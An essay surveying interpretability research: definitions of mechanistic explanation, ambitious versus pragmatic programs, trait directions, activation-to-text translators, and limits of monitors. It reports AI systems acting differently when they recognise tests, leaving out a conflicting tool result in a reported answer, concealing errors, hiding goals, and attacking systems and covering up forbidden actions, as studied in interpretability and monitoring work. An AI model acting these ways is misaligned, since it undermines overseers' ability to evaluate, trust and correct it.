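Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics will by itself be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning". They suggest trying to write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats using an image's pixel values. Nobody knows how to do this by hand, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory whose variables are widths, learning rates and data variances has no term for "dog", so it can't be used to identify which part of a network represents dogs.

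These regularities are also of limited use for predicting individual answers. The image generators are a partial exception, since we can often predict one model's picture by giving another model the same noise. A scaling law predicts only a model's average loss. Suppose that names in sentences like the one about Mary and John make up one token in a million. If the probability a model gave the right name fell from 90% to less than one in 20,000, its average loss would rise by only about 0.00001, so the scaling law would fit just as well if the model always answered "John".

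## What can each interpretability program hope to explain?

Most people who look inside language models want to explain particular facts, such as why one model misreported one result, and a theory of average loss can't explain these. They disagree about how much of the mechanism they need to understand. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, including an *ambitious* one that aims at complete understanding and a *pragmatic* one that aims at specific safety problems. Much of the argument between these two would be easier to settle if each side specified which facts it wants to explain.

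### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field by four conditions on its explanations:

- *Model-level:* they concern the network itself, not the software around it that picks words, runs searches or calls other models.
- *Ontic:* they refer to real things in the network, not to convenient fictions.
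- *Causal-mechanistic:* they trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. Correlations, general laws and statements of purpose don't qualify.
- *Falsifiable:* they make predictions that could turn out wrong.

An explanation of "Mary" by the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small fits this definition. An explanation by the training objective doesn't, because it cites a general tendency. Learning mechanics doesn't fit either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the excluded explanations belong to other kinds of research, not that they are useless.

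Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to do more than match a network's outputs. It must be *explanatorily faithful*, meaning that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations. A lookup table and a pizza network give the same answers to every addition problem, but the lookup table would be an unfaithful explanation of the pizza network because it has no circles or midpoints. They argue that every network has one ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of its own learned structures, so researchers have a definite target.

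That is hard to reconcile with the 45,543 explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny network. Requiring a match at every layer would rule out many of them. But a complete printout of the activations would match perfectly without helping anyone understand the network. An explanation therefore also has to compress, and how much it may discard depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, quoting Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision" and adding that someone must also choose how to measure precision. A developer who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a finer explanation than one who wants to nudge a chatbot's tone. Even if there is one ideal explanation, the two developers can reasonably use different approximations of it.

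### Ten circuits and a coincidence

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper, list the virtues that should make us prefer one explanation to another. Besides accuracy and simplicity, they include *co-explanation*, which measures how much better an explanation E accounts for the data together than for each item separately:

co-explanation = ln [ P(all the data | E) / (P(item 1 | E) × P(item 2 | E) × …) ]

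Suppose ten models all answer "Mary". On one explanation, ten unrelated circuits each have an independent 90% chance of producing that answer. The chance that all ten do so is the product of the separate chances, 0.9¹⁰ or about 35%, so the co-explanation is ln 1, or zero. On a rival explanation, a common cause has a 90% chance of making all ten models answer "Mary" and otherwise makes none of them do so. Each model's chance is still 90%, but the chance that all ten answer "Mary" is now also 90%, so the co-explanation is ln(0.90/0.35), or about 0.95. Their measure of *unification* averages co-explanation over the data one might have observed.

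Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations highly for accuracy and falsifiability but poorly for unification, co-explanation and use of general laws. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time. They don't favor explanations that share parts with those of related tasks, and they have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether cataloguing every feature in a model differs much from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

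Within one model, this weakness comes more from how researchers work than from circuits themselves. Induction heads take part in many tasks, and Gidi and colleagues found heads that serve the same grammatical purpose in several languages. The weakness is harder to fix across models, because a circuit explanation carries over only if the same parts keep doing the same job. Xu's three models depended on different kinds of head, and even within a model, many of the circuits that Rai and colleagues found no longer held when the task was reworded.

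Circuits and features are better suited to questions about one model, such as which component to change or what kind of unfamiliar input will cause errors. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this, and knowing that the label influenced the answer doesn't explain why it did. But researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to text about it, which explains the mistake and lets us predict similar ones. We still have to measure how often a label will change the answer, because we can't work that out from the neurons.

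Kästner and Crook argue that developers can't test every possible input, so they need to know how a system's components work together as a whole. That is a larger aim than explaining one circuit.

### The case for understanding everything

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the long-term agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The team planned to break a network into interpretable components and describe how those components interact.

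The best reason to want a complete account is that many safety questions are about everything a model might do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that people can currently find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) only by trying them. He suggests that if researchers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. Researchers with only a partial explanation can find one hazard in a model but can't rule out others.

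The ambitious program depends on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize. Cammarata gives a recent argument for optimism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata also co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation of such neurons is *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons for its features uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the features before they can study anything else.

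Cammarata now thinks the field misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that many early studies used, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

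testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarizes further evidence from Cammarata's company, Goodfire. When its researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model built from expert blocks, the loss rose by only 2.9%. That is less negligible than it sounds. If loss falls with the amount of training text with an exponent of 0.1, then training on about a quarter less text would raise it by the same amount. An average can also hide the complete loss of a rare ability.

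According to the post, people took up this research because models do unexpected things in new situations. This matters for Goodfire's results, because a label that fits every context in which a neuron fired during a study may not fit one the study left out.

Researchers can also understand a network's neurons without understanding the network. In the networks trained on modular addition, they knew that most neurons responded to simple waves in the two inputs, but still disagreed for years about whether the networks used the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or something else. A complete list of accurate labels would help the ambitious program a great deal, but explaining how the neurons work together could still be the hardest part.

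### A direction for a trait

Researchers can also work from the top down, starting with a trait such as dishonesty and looking for whatever in the activations goes with it. In a common method, they run the model on prompts that do and don't bring out the trait, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

They can then track the trait in new text by measuring how far the activations extend along v, or *steer* the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of v. They don't need to know which heads or neurons produce the trait.

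*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Lindsey's team used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests had found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. When the team subtracted a direction for this *evaluation awareness*, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction with a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on.

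The question was why the model scored 0%, and the direction was enough to support a good answer. The 8% is harder to interpret, because subtracting a vector may disturb a model in other ways. Nanda, Engels and colleagues regard ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty, though researchers can partly check for them by subtracting random vectors of the same length. The subtraction also only partly removed the model's awareness, so 8% isn't an estimate of how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

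The general argument for working top down is that the regularities we care about in a complex system may appear only at a large scale. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that studying single birds may not explain a flock, and that studying single traders may not explain a market. They also point out that people usually deal with a model as part of a larger system, which may let the model use tools, run it many times or combine it with other models. An explanation of the model alone may not cover what the whole system does. If honesty also appears only at a large scale, it makes sense to start by studying honesty rather than attention heads.

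This argument is a reason to look for coarse variables, but not to trust the first one we find. A liquid's molecules affect its flow through a pipe only by setting its viscosity, but nobody has shown that a trait affects behaviour only through one direction. The direction may instead be like total cholesterol, which can be high for a harmless reason.

Coarse measures have already failed in this way. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 are an example, since a test score indicates how a model behaves elsewhere only if the model treats tests like any other situation. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also imagine a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". This detector would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such cases but miss strategic deception.

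To generalize within a model, a direction has to keep tracking the same trait in new contexts. Its numbers can't be reused in another model, because the hundredth entry in one model's activations has no connection with the hundredth entry in another's. Researchers can reuse only the method for finding the direction, and they have to test the result again in each model.

### Turning activations into text

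A direction gives one number for a trait that someone has thought of in advance. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible method, in which researchers train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Training requires activations paired with descriptions, and these pairs are hard to obtain.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way round most of this problem. They trained two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other has to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

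1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

The score is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. Initial training on text summaries brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such translators for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. The descriptions became more informative with training in all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus translator's improvement from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The Opus translator explained less variance than the other two throughout but did best on four of the five tests, so variance explained is a poor guide to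 which model's descriptions are most useful.

The similar results suggest that the method carries over between related models. They don't show that the models share internal states, because each model needed its own translator.

The descriptions also include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, because nobody can look up what was happening inside the model.

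The researchers tested some descriptions by intervening on the model. In one case, Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description of its activations, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. Strong enough steering changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The descriptions therefore capture, imperfectly, something that influences the output.

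They still leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and we don't know how much of the model's behaviour depends on the unexplained part. Even a small part of an activation can determine a yes-or-no answer. Researchers could apply Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance by giving the model different activations that fit the same description and checking whether its behaviour changes.

The averaging method also matters. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, discuss a tool that reads the concepts in a model's middle layers by averaging the effects of small changes at many positions in a text. When every position had equal weight, noisy positions spoiled the average. The readings improved when the researchers grouped similar activations and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings.

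### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, to which Nanda and Engels belong, used to aim at complete reverse-engineering. It now tries to "directly solve problems on the critical path to AGI [artificial general intelligence] going well". The team picks a real goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and then a *proxy task*, something measurable in today's models that should track progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he called "really boring" but effective.

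The change came partly from disappointment. Nanda, Engels and colleagues list several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, including self-repair, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and behaviour that now extends over many steps and tool calls. They also regret having judged autoencoders mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. They learned much more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on autoencoder features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but the probes mostly didn't. Autoencoders were still useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

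A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. Fraser-Taliente et al. gave AI agents a version of this task, and the agents found the cause of the model's misalignment more often when they had the text translations.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* for judging research by whether it improves a chosen metric. People can improve a metric without learning why a model behaves as it does, a risk that Nanda, Engels and colleagues, who wrote *A Pragmatic Vision*, also warn about. They recommend repeatedly checking whether the metric still tracks the real goal. This is sensible advice for today's models, but researchers can't yet do the check on future models, which the team most wants to make safe.

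The pragmatic approach is a policy for choosing between levels of explanation, and doesn't favour any one level. It works best when an explanation has consequences that someone can check soon. It is much less suited to showing that a model has *no* hidden goal, because no number of successful proxy tasks amounts to a complete search.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. According to Lindsey, it now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey writes that this makes it more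 urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason is the need to work out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Forensic work will often need fine detail. If a model attacks a real company's servers, investigators will want to know whether it thought the attack was an exercise, and they can't learn that from a general account of how such models behave.

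### A fault in one model

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Most models don't do this. Arguments from universality explain why something stays the same when the details vary, so they can't explain this fault, which depended on a detail, as water's critical temperature does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the cause by translating activations into text. In one conversation, the model seemed to persistently represent the user as a native Russian speaker. This idea appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. The model had apparently learned to infer the user's "real"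 language from faint clues.

The important detail was therefore in the data, not in a circuit. Developers could remove the faulty examples without knowing which heads had learned from them. Other models might well develop the same fault if trained on similar examples, so there may be a general rule, but nobody could have known to look for it before someone investigated this model.

In another case, the investigators did need to look at how the model produced its answer. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It might have been planning to deceive the user, or it might have trusted its own calculation. A developer would respond very differently to these two possibilities.

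The text translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and deception appeared in them only at the point where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for the tool's 92. This is good evidence that the model relied on its own calculation. The evidence that it hadn't planned to deceive anyone is weaker, because a translator that leaves out a fifth or more of the variance could have missed a plan.

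### One harm, many internal states

Multiple realizability seems to support leaving out details, but some alignment researchers have used it to argue that detailed explanations are unsafe to rely on:

1. A network can represent a concept, or produce a behaviour, through many different internal states.
2. A mechanistic explanation covers only the states that someone has studied.
3. So explaining how a model does something harmful in one case may not help to recognize the same harm when it arises in another way.

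They cite self-repair as evidence for the first step, along with experiments in which a network's activations changed greatly while its behaviour stayed the same. They expect the problem to get worse as models grow, because larger models have room for more alternatives.

The first step is plausible, but it concerns what a network *can* do, and the strongest evidence for it comes from experiments designed to produce such changes. The number of ways a model could do something is a poor guide to how many it uses in practice. Finding that out would require counting the mechanisms behind real incidents.

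The second step is too strong. Many different mutations cause retinitis pigmentosa, but they all lead to the death of the same cells, so one account of that stage covers every case. Different internal routes to a harmful action may also pass through a common stage, such as recognizing that nobody is watching. They certainly converge when the model acts, though by then it may be too late to prevent the harm. Researchers can investigate whether they converge earlier for each behaviour.

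The argument also counts against coarse methods, which its supporters might hope to use instead. A trait direction is itself one pattern of activation, and a model might show the trait without it. A purely behavioural description, such as "it sometimes conceals its errors", covers every internal process that could produce the behaviour only because it mentions none of them, and it gives no warning before the model acts.

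The rest of the argument still matters, because a monitor's success rate can depend on the current mixture of causes, like the cancer risk of an average smoker in Sober's example. Suppose a model conceals errors in 1,000 conversations, 900 times through one mechanism and 100 times through another, and a monitor detects only the first mechanism. It catches 90% of cases. If the developers then train the model until the first mechanism disappears, the monitor will catch none of the remaining 100 cases, although the monitor itself has not changed.

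Researchers can test how far an explanation extends by finding a mechanism in one set of incidents and looking for it in another set collected by a different method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something like this with the language fault. They examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language, and the translations always mentioned that language well before the model used it. One kind of faulty training example could explain all five switches, even if the model handles Russian and Arabic differently internally. But five conversations are a very small sample, and the researchers picked them because the fault was already visible.
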